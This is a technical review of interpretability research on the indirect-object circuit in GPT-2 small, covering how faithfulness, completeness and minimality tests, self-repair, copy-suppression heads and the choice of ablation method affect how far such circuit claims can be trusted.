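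### A circuit half the size comes closer to the model

For comparison, the researchers built a "naive" circuit with 13 heads, half the number in the full circuit. It keeps the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous-token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads. Its faithfulness gap is 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit.

The naive circuit's smaller gap is presumably an accident, so it doesn't show that this circuit describes the model better. The naive circuit omits the two negative name movers, which lower the logit difference. Removing them from the full circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, well above the model's 3.56. The naive circuit also omits the backup heads and the fuzzy heads, most of which raise the logit difference, so the omissions presumably largely offset each other.

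In the completeness tests, the model performed much better than the naive circuit when the researchers removed the same random subsets or whole classes of heads from both. For example, ablating all three name movers reduces the model's logit difference by only 5%, because other heads take over, but the naive circuit has no such heads. The full circuit's 13 additional heads include some of these, so it behaves more like the model under simple removals. In the worst cases found by greedy search, however, the two circuits did about equally badly, so the additional heads brought no clear improvement.

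### Does every head matter?

Minimality requires that for every head *v* in the circuit there is some subset *K* of the other heads for which

|*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)|

is large. For most heads, Wang and colleagues chose *K* from the other members of the same class. The results for six of the heads show how much the effects vary:

| Head *v* | Other heads removed (*K*) | Logit difference before removing *v* | After removing *v* | Change as a share of 3.56 |
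|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover 9.9 | None | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Name mover 9.6 | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| Duplicate-token head 0.1 | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 2.2 | 2.28 | 1.31 | 27% |
| S-inhibition head 7.3 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 5% |
| Backup name mover 9.0 | All other name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

All 26 heads changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's original value. The researchers concluded that none was irrelevant, though they conceded that some contribute little.

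This test is much easier to pass than completeness, which a single subset can refute. To justify a head, the researchers needed only one subset, out of about 34 million, for which the head's effect was large. They set no threshold for "large". Head 9.0's effect was 1%, a change of 0.04 in the logit difference, measured after most of the circuit's output heads had been removed.

The formula also ignores the direction of the change, so a head can pass the test without helping with the task. For example, once heads 9.9 and 10.0 have been removed, removing name mover 9.6 as well improves performance from 1.91 to 2.11, and this counts in favour of keeping 9.6. Counting such effects is reasonable because a description of the model should include parts that work against the right answer.

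The first row of the table conflicts with the headline score of 87%. No other heads have been removed in that row, so the value before removing head 9.9 should be the logit difference of the intact circuit. That value is 2.62, which would be a recovery of 74%, while a recovery of 87% implies 3.10. Wang and colleagues don't comment on the mismatch. The figures may come from different versions of the circuit or of the test, but without an explanation the 87% is less reliable.

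### Prompts in which both names occur twice

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality concern the choice of heads. The researchers also tested the algorithm by using it to predict when the model would make mistakes. If the model discards repeated names, it should make more mistakes when a prompt repeats both names. To create such prompts, they inserted a short sentence about the recipient, such as one saying that Mary had a good day, before the clause in which John gives her something.

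The model's average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of prompts on which it preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. To check whether the extra sentence alone caused this, the researchers also inserted the same kind of sentence about John. The logit difference was then 3.64, and the model preferred the wrong name on only 0.4% of prompts.

The prediction was right about the direction of the effect. Taken literally, though, the algorithm would leave no name to output when both names occur twice. The model still preferred the right name on more than three-quarters of these prompts, so it must use information that the three steps don't include. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which their analysis did not cover. They left the circuit's behaviour on these prompts for later work,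 and acknowledged that someone could have found such simple examples without knowing the circuit.

### A needlessly large circuit that passes every test

In 2024, Niels and Iván, two participants in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars research training programme, imagined small models to examine the definitions. In one model, node A can perform the task perfectly on its own, while two other nodes always output −1 and +1. The model adds all three outputs, so the two constants cancel, but the sum is wrong if only one constant is present. Performance *F* is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and removing a node means setting its output to zero.

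| Nodes left intact | Performance |
|---|---|
| A, −1, +1 (the full model) | 1 |
| A, −1 | 0 |
| A, +1 | 0 |
| −1, +1 | 0 |
| A | 1 |

A circuit made of all three nodes is faithful, because |1 − 1| = 0. It is also complete, because the circuit and the model are identical and stay identical when the same nodes are removed from both. With *K* empty, removing any one node (−1, +1 or A) lowers performance from 1 to 0. Every node therefore has the largest possible minimality score, so the circuit passes the minimality test too.

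Node A alone also passes the tests. Its performance matches the model's. Removing A from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit empty and the model with two constants that cancel, so neither can do the task. Removing A changes performance from 1 to 0. The two constant nodes are therefore superfluous, but the minimality test can't detect this because it removes one node at a time, and each constant is needed only to cancel the other. Niels and Iván conclude that the test should include removing groups of nodes.

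The result also depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. If the two constants count as a single node, removing it changes nothing, so the larger circuit is no longer minimal. Splitting that node in two makes the circuit minimal without changing the computation, although one would expect a finer division to make superfluous parts easier to find.

The same model shows that a poor completeness score does not always mean something is missing. A circuit of A and +1 has a performance of 0, so it is neither faithful nor complete. Adding −1 would repair it, but so would removing +1. The circuit still counts as minimal because removing +1 changes performance from 0 to 1, and the formula counts that change as evidence that +1 is needed, even though it is an improvement.

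A second imaginary model has a node B1 that does part of the task and suppresses a spare node, B2, which takes over only if B1 is removed. As with the two parallel chains, a circuit that omits the spare is faithful but incomplete, so the definition requires a circuit to include every spare node. Niels and Iván think there are arguments for and against this requirement. On the Mary and John prompt, the eight backup name movers could be seen as part of how GPT-2 small does the task, or as part of how it compensates for damage that the experimenters caused.

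The example with the constants does not apply directly to the 26-head circuit because Wang and colleagues used mean ablation. The mean of a constant is the constant itself, so ablating −1 or +1 would have no effect, and the test would correctly reject both nodes. The problem would return with two nodes whose outputs vary from prompt to prompt but always cancel, at least if performance is measured as the share of correct answers. If it is measured as the average logit difference, the errors from removing one node could average out to zero.

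GPT-2 small provides a real example of why removing heads one at a time is not enough. All 26 heads in the circuit pass the minimality test, but removing 13 of them together, which leaves the naive circuit, brings the logit difference closer to the full model's. Unlike in the example with node A, though, the smaller circuit does worse on completeness, so those 13 heads are superfluous only when judged by faithfulness.

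## Which parts of GPT-2 small did the indirect object account leave unexplained?

The 26 heads recover 87% of the logit difference with all 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small running, and Wang and colleagues did not explain what those layers do. They also could only guess why the circuit's two negative heads lower the logit of the right answer and why its backup heads make up for missing name movers. Later researchers have explained one of the negative heads in detail and revised the account of the backup heads.

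### The MLP layers that every test left running

Wang and colleagues focused on attention heads because the task depends on moving information between token positions, which only heads can do. In an appendix, they removed MLP layers from the full model, first one at a time and then eleven at once.

| MLP layers removed | Effect on the logit difference (normally 3.56) |
|---|---|
| The first layer | Changes sign, so the model prefers "John" |
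| Any one of the later layers | Little change |
| All eleven later layers | Falls to −1.1 |

A logit difference of −1.1 means that "John" is about three times as probable as "Mary". That is a recovery of −31%, even though all 144 attention heads were still running. If the ablation had only erased the information about which name is right, the logit difference would have been near zero. The remaining components apparently still distinguish the two names, but make the wrong one more probable.

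The first layer's role is the easiest to explain. Researchers usually treat it as an extension of the token embeddings, because later heads receive each token after this layer has modified it. Without this layer, those heads lose much of their information about which token is at which position, whatever the task.

The other eleven layers are harder to interpret. Their individual effects may be small but add up, or several layers may do the same thing, so that removing one changes little. Removing all eleven at once may also give the later heads inputs unlike any they received in training, in which case the failure would be weak evidence that the layers do anything specific to names.

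*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) confirms the result for single layers. It reports that the MLP layers other than the first still made no significant contribution after further training on the IOI task or on corrupted versions of it. But layers that each contribute little could still contribute a lot together, so this doesn't explain the −1.1.

The completeness test can't detect that the account omits the MLP layers, because these layers run in both the circuit and the full model and the test never removes them. Even a perfect score would have shown only that the circuit contains all the relevant attention heads.

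The account also doesn't describe any part the MLP layers play in the connections between heads. Path patching holds the other heads fixed but lets the MLP layers change, so a "direct" effect of one head on another includes any effect that passes through the MLP layers between them. When an S-inhibition head changes a name mover's query, some of the computation may therefore take place in those layers.

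### Head 10.7 suppresses copying in all kinds of text

Wang and colleagues speculated that the two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, help the model hedge. Loss is especially high when the model is confident and wrong, so a head that makes predictions less confident could reduce the average loss even if it hurts performance on IOI prompts.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, identified a more specific function for head 10.7:

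1. Earlier components predict a token that already occurs in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. The head's query depends on this prediction, so the head attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes the right word, "war", more probable.

On the Mary and John prompt, the name movers predict "Mary". Head 10.7 then attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, though not enough to change the model's answer. This makes the prediction worse here because copying an earlier name happens to be correct.

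McDougall and colleagues first examined the head on ordinary web text. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which accounted for half of its total reduction in loss. In 80% of the sample, the head behaved as described, meaning that one of the model's top ten predictions was already in the text, was among the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

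The head's weights support the same description. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token places it among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most. The attention weights also favour the predicted token. When the query contained only the prediction of a given token, the best-matching key belonged to that token in 95.7% of cases. The match was much weaker when the researchers used the token's ordinary encoding as the query. This suggests that the head was not simply matching similar vectors, which was possible because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to produce logits.

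To measure how much of the head's effect this description covers, they removed everything else that the head does. The head could draw only on the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and could only lower the logits of those tokens. The formula was

effect explained = 100 × (1 − *D*(restricted head) / *D*(no direct effect))

where *D* is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. In the denominator, the researchers mean-ablated the head's direct effect, which is what its own output contributes to the logits without passing through later components. The restricted head retained 76.9% of the effect, and 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where the head mattered most. Restricting only the attention left 95.2%, while restricting only the output left 81.1%. Most of the unexplained part is therefore in what the head writes, not in where it attends.

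This test is much broader than the one for the whole IOI circuit because it uses ordinary text and compares the entire output distribution, not just two names. However, it is lenient about attention, since the researchers chose the predicted tokens themselves instead of deriving the choice from the head's weights. A stricter version, which limited the query to the predictions of tokens in the text, recovered less. Their account also doesn't specify exactly when the head suppresses a token or how strongly.

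The 76.9% figure applies only to head 10.7. Head 11.10 also suppresses copying and partly compensates when researchers remove 10.7, but McDougall and colleagues did not give a comparable figure for it.

Their findings neither confirm nor refute the guess about hedging. By their measure, head 10.7 reduces the model's overconfidence, which fits the guess. But they also report that removing the head's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident on balance. These results are hard to reconcile, because removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more confident.

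It is still unclear why head 10.7 forms, although its function is now fairly well understood. McDougall and colleagues caution that any effect on confidence may be a by-product. These heads might instead form because they correct naive copying by earlier layers, or because they stop the model from repeating the current token, a tendency that can arise when encoding and output share a matrix. The second explanation would not account for the weaker copy suppression that also occurs in models without a shared matrix.

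### How backup heads distort ablation scores

When Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had previously contributed little became the main contributors, and the negative heads lowered the logit difference less. One of the negative heads, 10.7, began to raise it.

Researchers call this self-repair, and it makes an ablation's effect a poor measure of what a component normally contributes. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit. If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3, and the ablation understates the head's direct contribution by 60%. Path patching avoids much of this problem because it holds the other heads at their ordinary values, which is how researchers first found the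 name movers.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much each head after the name movers compensates on the IOI task when the name movers are removed. They divided the change in each head's direct effect by the total change across all such heads. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation. Copy suppression explains this, because removing the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary" and leaves these heads less to suppress.

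The name movers' output normally makes backup heads attend less to the name, so when that output is missing, they attend to the name more and copy it more. To find out which part of the output matters, the researchers removed the component that directly raises the logit of "Mary". Most backup heads responded much as before, so they must depend on other information in the name movers' output, which the researchers did not identify.

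### Self-repair beyond the IOI task

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages it to work even when parts are missing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, although dropout could still contribute to it in GPT-2 small.

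The experiment used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking for an athlete's sport. The researchers replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which often lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

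Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead of whole layers and used general text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in several families of models, including GPT-2 small, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the later components overcompensated, so removing a head improved the prediction.

Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If *S* is the divisor before the ablation and *S*′ the divisor after it, then with no other response from later components

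change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

Suppose that the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The change is then 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so normalisation offsets almost two-fifths of the 0.51 drop without any component taking over the head's function.

Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, but they calculated this by dividing the repair from normalisation by the head's direct effect rather than by total self-repair. The figure may not apply to IOI, because normalisation rescales both names' logits together. A 2% increase in scale would add only about 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56.

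Some MLP neurons also compensate for removed heads, in much the same way as the copy-suppression heads. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this effect, but they differ between prompts. In one small model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined. The IOI tests left the MLP layers running, so such neurons could have partly offset the removal of heads there too.

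Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than for measuring exact effects, because finding a circuit only requires separating important components from unimportant ones. The risk of misclassification is greatest for borderline components, such as the eight backup heads, which were included in the IOI circuit because they met an arbitrary 2% threshold.

### Do the backup heads switch on?

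Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair reflects opposition already present in the intact model, rather than heads that are idle until another fails, as the term "backup" suggests. They call a component that provides this opposition a counterweight. Head 10.7 is an example, because it always pushes against the name movers' prediction, and pushes less when the prediction weakens.

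An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a component that switches on. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the name movers' signal in steps. They paired each IOI prompt with a version in which the two names were exchanged, and set the output of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 to

midpoint + λ × (own output − partner's output) / 2

where the midpoint is the average of the outputs on the two prompts. At λ = 1 the heads have their normal output, at 0 the output no longer distinguishes the names, and at −1 it is the output from the partner prompt. At each step, they measured how much each later head contributed to the logit difference and fitted a straight line:

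contribution = constant + γλ

A counterweight has a negative γ, so its contribution rises steadily as the signal weakens. The contribution of a head that switches on would stay flat at first and then rise.

Of the ten heads the researchers tested in layers 10 and 11, seven followed the line, all with a negative γ. Head 10.7 had by far the largest coefficient in magnitude, −0.886, which agrees with the copy-suppression account. The other negative head, 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled 10.7, through which 11.10 receives much of the signal.

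The results for the eight published backup heads are less uniform:

| Backup head | Behaviour before the name movers are removed | γ (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Resembles a name mover | Not testable |
| 10.1 | Resembles a name mover | −0.004 (0.006) |
| 10.6 | Resembles a name mover | −0.012 (0.007) |
| 10.10 | Resembles a name mover | −0.018 (0.007) |
| 10.2 | Attends equally to both names and copies both | −0.084 (0.006) |
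| 11.9 | Attends equally to both names and copies both | −0.018 (0.002) |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John" and copies it | −0.127 (0.010) |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" | Not testable |

The description "backup" is misleading for heads 9.0 and 9.7. They are in the same layer as two of the name movers and one layer before the third, so they never receive the name movers' output, and their own output is the same whether or not the name movers are present. They may matter more once the name movers are gone, but they can't be responding to their removal.

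Heads 10.1 and 10.6 resemble name movers, yet showed no measurable response to the changing signal. The test may have missed a response because it varied only what differs between the paired prompts. If these heads respond to a general sign that some name has been copied, that sign would be part of the midpoint and stay constant throughout. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that are inactive in the intact model and switch on after an ablation.

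Their check of the fit is also limited, because the steps they held back lay between the ones they had used. It shows that the response is smooth, but not that it is exactly linear. Their classification depends on details of the analysis, and all ten heads passed when a different reference was used. Their list of backup heads also includes 11.6, which is not in the original circuit. The evidence for a standing counterweight is strong for head 10.7, moderate for heads such as 10.2 and 11.2, and lacking for the backup heads that most resemble name movers.

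### Earlier heads that are still mostly labels

The later studies don't contradict the name movers' basic role. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also supports the account's broad flow of information. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features of which only a few are active at once, and found close agreement with the published heads. But it also found that the mechanism differs subtly depending on whether "Mary" or "John" comes first. The original analysis averaged over both orders, which would hide such differences. The comparison covers only one example and its variant, so it doesn't establish how general the differences are.

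There is good evidence about what the S-inhibition heads pass on, but less about how they work. Their position signal seems to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John" rather than an absolute position in the sentence. When Wang and colleagues replaced the signal with one from prompts that had a longer opening but the same distance between the names, the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. They could not explain why these heads attend to the second "John".

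The evidence is weakest for the duplicate-token heads. Showing that they detect repetition would require checking that their query and key weights match identical tokens, and that their output weights copy information about position. Wang and colleagues checked neither. Head 0.10 did not show the expected attention pattern on random tokens, although in ordinary text it attends to earlier occurrences of a repeated name. The original account also does not explain how the induction heads produce a position signal, since the tests they passed concern copying the next token.

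## How far does a faithfulness score depend on how the rest of the model is removed?

The IOI circuit's score of 87% comes from one test, in which Wang and colleagues mean-ablated whole heads and followed the token positions that the circuit specifies. Miller and colleagues scored the same circuit with other settings that seemed equally reasonable, and got some results above 100% and others below 0%.

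### Six choices in an ablation test

Miller and colleagues break an ablation test down into six choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity (what counts as one part) | Layers, attention heads and MLP layers, heads with separate query, key and value inputs, single neurons, or learned features |
| Component | Nodes, edges, or branches, which are complete paths from input to output |
| Value | Zeros, a mean, the activation on another prompt, or an activation distorted by random noise |
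| Token positions | All positions, or specific ones |
| Direction | Remove information from a run on the clean prompt, or restore it to a run on the corrupted prompt |
| Set | The circuit or its complement |

How precisely a test can match a hypothesis depends on whether it ablates nodes, edges or branches. If a circuit includes a head's connection to an S-inhibition head but not its connection to a name mover, node ablation can't test the two connections separately. Edge ablation can, and branch ablation can also separate the routes by which information reached the first head. Causal scrubbing uses branches, but their number grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues left branches out of their experiments.

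Direction and set together determine what counts as success.

| Prompt | Intervention | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | Performance collapses |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit's clean activations | Performance returns |
| Clean | Ablate the complement | Performance survives |
| Corrupted | Restore the complement's clean activations | Performance stays poor |

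Restoring the circuit and ablating the complement both test whether the circuit is enough for the task, but restoring lets more information through. A head's stored output from the clean prompt reflects the work of all earlier components, including those outside the circuit. For example, suppose an IOI circuit contains only the three name movers. Their stored outputs favour "Mary", so restoring them could bring back the right answer even though the circuit omits everything that led them to "Mary". If researchers instead ablate the complement on the clean prompt, the name movers receive ablated inputs, and the test reveals that the circuit is missing components.

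Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same settings. The studies include ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits automatically, and work on how models recall facts.

| Study | Granularity | Component | Value | Positions | Direction | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Node | Clean prompt | All | Restore | Circuit |
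| Factual recall | Layers | Node | Clean prompt | Specific | Restore | Circuit |
| IOI | Heads | Node | Mean | Specific | Remove | Complement |
| ACDC | Heads, MLP layers | Edge | Corrupted prompt | All | Remove | Complement |
| Docstring | Heads | Node | Clean prompt | All | Restore | Circuit |
| Greater-than | Heads, MLP layers | Path | Corrupted prompt | All | Remove | Complement |
| Sports facts | Heads, MLP layers | Path | Corrupted prompt | Specific | Remove | Complement |

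These settings are for evaluating a finished circuit, and some researchers used different ones to find the circuit. Wang and colleagues, for example, searched by patching paths but evaluated by ablating nodes. The docstring row is less certain than the rest because an appendix by Miller and colleagues describes that test as resample ablation of the complement.

The studies also differ in what they measure after the ablation. The IOI score uses the logit difference and ACDC uses KL divergence, while the docstring score is the share of prompts on which the right answer has the highest logit.

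### Rescoring the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular token positions, but they tested its faithfulness by ablating only nodes. Miller and colleagues therefore ablated edges as well. They also compared mean ablation with resample ablation, basing both on prompts with three unrelated names. Finally, they compared ablating at specific token positions with ablating at all positions.

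| Change to the test | Effect on recovery |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower, though the difference is statistically significant only for nodes |
| Ablate at all positions instead of following the specified ones | Consistently lower |

The increase under edge ablation is surprising because edge ablation should remove more of the model. Like node ablation, it disconnects the heads outside the circuit, but it also cuts any connection the hypothesis leaves out between two circuit heads. Some of these additional connections presumably work against the right answer.

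Edge ablation at the specified positions is the closest test of what Wang and colleagues claimed, and its median recovery was well over 100%, so the circuit as they drew it typically favours the right name much more strongly than GPT-2 small does. Miller and colleagues argue that this result would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

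The score also varies with the order of the names in the prompt. The correct answer, Mary, comes first in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and second in prompts that start with "When John and Mary". The score was systematically higher when Mary came second, and a single percentage averages over both orders.

The score also depends on how many prompts the mean is taken over. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template. Miller and colleagues found that recovery rose steadily as they used more prompts, and they note in a post about the paper that about four are enough to reproduce the 87%. Their explanation is that a mean over few prompts pushes the model towards particular wrong names. With four prompts, each contributes a quarter of the average, compared with 1% when there are 100, so the average output of a head that writes names still contains a clear trace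 of each name. Resampling is in effect a mean over a single prompt, so the same explanation may account for its lower scores.

### Averaging before or after dividing

Recovery is a ratio, and researchers can average it over prompts in two ways. Wang and colleagues first averaged the logit differences and then divided:

ratio of averages = 100 × (average of the circuit's logit differences) / (average of the model's logit differences)

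The alternative is to compute a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages:

average of ratios = average of [100 × (circuit's logit difference) / (model's logit difference)]

Two invented prompts show how far apart these can be.

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Ratio of averages | 2.5 | 2 | 80% |
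| Average of ratios | | | 125% |

The ratio of averages weights each prompt by the model's logit difference. Prompt 1 gets four-fifths of the weight and Prompt 2 gets one-fifth, so the result is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 200% = 80%. The average of ratios weights both prompts equally, so it is very sensitive to prompts on which the model barely prefers the right name. If the model's logit difference on Prompt 2 were 0.01, recovery there would be 20,000%, and that prompt would almost entirely determine the average.

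On the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues also found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores. The ratio of averages is more stable, but readers can't tell from either summary that the circuit in this example is wrong by a factor of two on both prompts.

### A model whose correct circuit depends on the ablation

Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2 small, so a change in the score could mean that one of the tests is faulty. Miller and colleagues therefore turned to models built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. They knew how each model worked because they could read its program.

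One of these models reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w", the answers are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. The computation uses only the input, one MLP layer and one attention head. The model uses only the position of each letter from the edge that runs directly from the input to the head.

Whether this edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation:

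1. Zero ablation erases the information about position. The head needs it, so the output changes and the circuit has to include the edge.
2. Resample ablation replaces the edge's activation with its value on another sequence. The third letter is in third position in both sequences, so the head receives the same information about position as before. The output doesn't change, and the circuit can omit the edge.

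The developers of ACDC had used this model to compare their algorithm with two other search methods. They took the circuit under zero ablation as the correct answer, but all three methods used resampling or an approximation of it. A method therefore lost points for leaving out an edge that made no difference in its own test. Miller and colleagues instead took the circuit under resampling as the correct answer, and adapted the other two methods to work with edges rather than nodes. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. Matching the ablations also made perfect recovery possible on a second compiled model, which reverses sequences.

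Both circuits are exactly right for their own test, so noise can't explain the disagreement. Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers need to specify the ablation as well as the prompts to define an optimal circuit. For this model, that means deciding whether working out each letter's position is part of the task.

### Ablation also moves the baseline

The sports-facts circuit comes from the language model Pythia-2.8B. A typical prompt states that Tiger Woods plays golf and then asks for the sport of Phil Simms, a football player. The corrupted prompt asks about an athlete from a different sport, such as Babe Ruth. Miller and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model ranked the right sport highest among football, baseball and basketball.

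Mean-ablating the whole model gave an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing randomly among three sports. Resampling the whole model from the corrupted prompt gave 0%. The corrupted prompt always names a player of another sport, so resampling gives the model evidence for a wrong answer.

A score of 20% would therefore be worse than chance under mean ablation but better than the ablated model's score under resampling. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) allows for this by subtracting the ablated model's score from both the circuit's score and the full model's before dividing, much as the recovery formula for loss does. If the full model gets every sports prompt right and the circuit gets half of them right, recovery is 25% with a baseline of 33%, and 50% with a baseline of 0%. After the subtraction, zero means no better than the ablated model, but scores from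 different ablations still aren't on the same scale.

In the retest, the circuit scored 0% with resample ablation, no better than the ablated model, and much higher with mean ablation. This doesn't refute the original claim, because the aim was to locate where the model recalls a player's sport, not to find every component involved.

Resample ablation can make a circuit look worse than it is when the rest of the model supplies evidence for the wrong answer, as it does here. This complicates the common view, found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), that performance under resample ablation is an upper bound on what a circuit could do alone. That view is plausible when the rest of the model supplies useful context that both prompts share.

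### Zhang and Nanda's recommendations

Because of this sensitivity, some researchers have looked for better settings. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) studied how settings affect the search for important heads. They ran the model on a corrupted prompt, restored one head's output from the clean prompt, and measured how much of the model's performance returned.

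Their first recommendation is to corrupt a prompt by swapping tokens rather than by adding random noise to the token embeddings. On the IOI task, they either changed the second "John" to "Mary" or added noise to it. The swap produces another ordinary IOI prompt, with "John" as the right answer, so the heads keep working as usual. Noise disrupted the name movers, which gave 58% of their attention to the right name on clean prompts, but with noise gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered 104% of the lost logit difference after a swap, but only 49% after noise. Noise also made duplicate-token head 0.10 appear to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

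Zhang and Nanda also recommend measuring the logit difference rather than the probability of the right answer, because probability can miss heads that make that answer less likely. After the swap, the original answer, "Mary", had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring such a head could lower it by at most 0.03. They counted a head as important if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which required a fall of at least 0.027. Restoring negative name mover 11.10 lowered the probability by 0.022, so they missed it. They detected both negative heads when they used the logit difference.

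Their third finding, that the results depend on which names are corrupted, is harder to turn into a rule. They detected at most one of the three name movers when they corrupted the second "John", but almost every method detected all three when they instead changed the earlier "John" and "Mary". They attribute this to different corruptions tracing different information through the model, and recommend trying several.

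Noise and probability can both misrepresent a head that the researchers already understand, which is evidence of faulty measurement. The choice of tokens is instead a decision about the task, since each corruption reveals heads that the other misses. The choice of metric is also partly a decision about the task, because Zhang and Nanda favour the logit difference partly for ignoring a head that raises the logits of all names equally.

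### Choosing the least harmful replacement

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, looked for a replacement value that would remove information without adding any. They distinguish two ways in which ablating a component can reduce performance. Deletion removes information that the model needs, and only this effect shows how much the component matters. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts the model in a state that never occurred in training.

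To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's activation with a constant *a*\*, chosen as

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average of *L*(*M* with the component set to *a*, *M*)

where *M* is the full model and *L* measures how far the ablated model's predictions differ from the full model's. In their experiments with circuits, *L* is the KL divergence. They find the constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it step by step to reduce the loss.

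No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage than the best constant value. Zero ablation and mean ablation each use a constant, so neither can do better than the best one. Resampling from a random prompt draws from many possible values, and its loss is the average of the losses for those values, so the best constant must do at least as well. Since the best constant also carries no information about the prompt, any extra damage under another prompt-independent method must come from spoofing.

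Li and Janson compared the methods on the IOI task, first by ablating single heads and MLP layers and then by searching for the best circuits of 1,000 edges.

| Ablation method | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of damage under this method, median component | Reduction in circuit loss when optimal ablation replaces this method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | Not tested |
| Mean | 33.0% | 62% |
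| Resample from a random IOI prompt | 17.7% | 88% |
| Resample from the same sentence with unrelated names | 88.9% | 32% |

By this measure, most of the damage from zero, mean and random resample ablation comes from spoofing. Resampling from the same sentence with unrelated names did much better on single components, probably because the two prompts share most of their words, so the replacement value fits its surroundings. But this value depends on the prompt, so it can also pass on useful information.

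The published circuits compare better with alternatives under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the published one for IOI and 42% less for greater-than. Under the other methods, smaller circuits had 84–85% less loss than the published one for IOI and 70–84% less for greater-than. Li and Janson see this as evidence for their method, because researchers had chosen the published circuits after carefully studying the mechanism. But that argument assumes that the published circuits are good, so it can't also be independent evidence that they are.

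Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think a model is unlikely to contain many such mechanisms, since they would waste capacity. However, the redundancy among the IOI heads makes the risk hard to dismiss. Like mean ablation, optimal ablation can preserve the information that a name comes next.

### The reference set in larger models

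These problems also occur in models larger than GPT-2 small. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, including Qwen3-4B. The models had to infer from labelled examples which of two arbitrary labels fits a new sentence. Performance is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, measured in nats (natural-log units).

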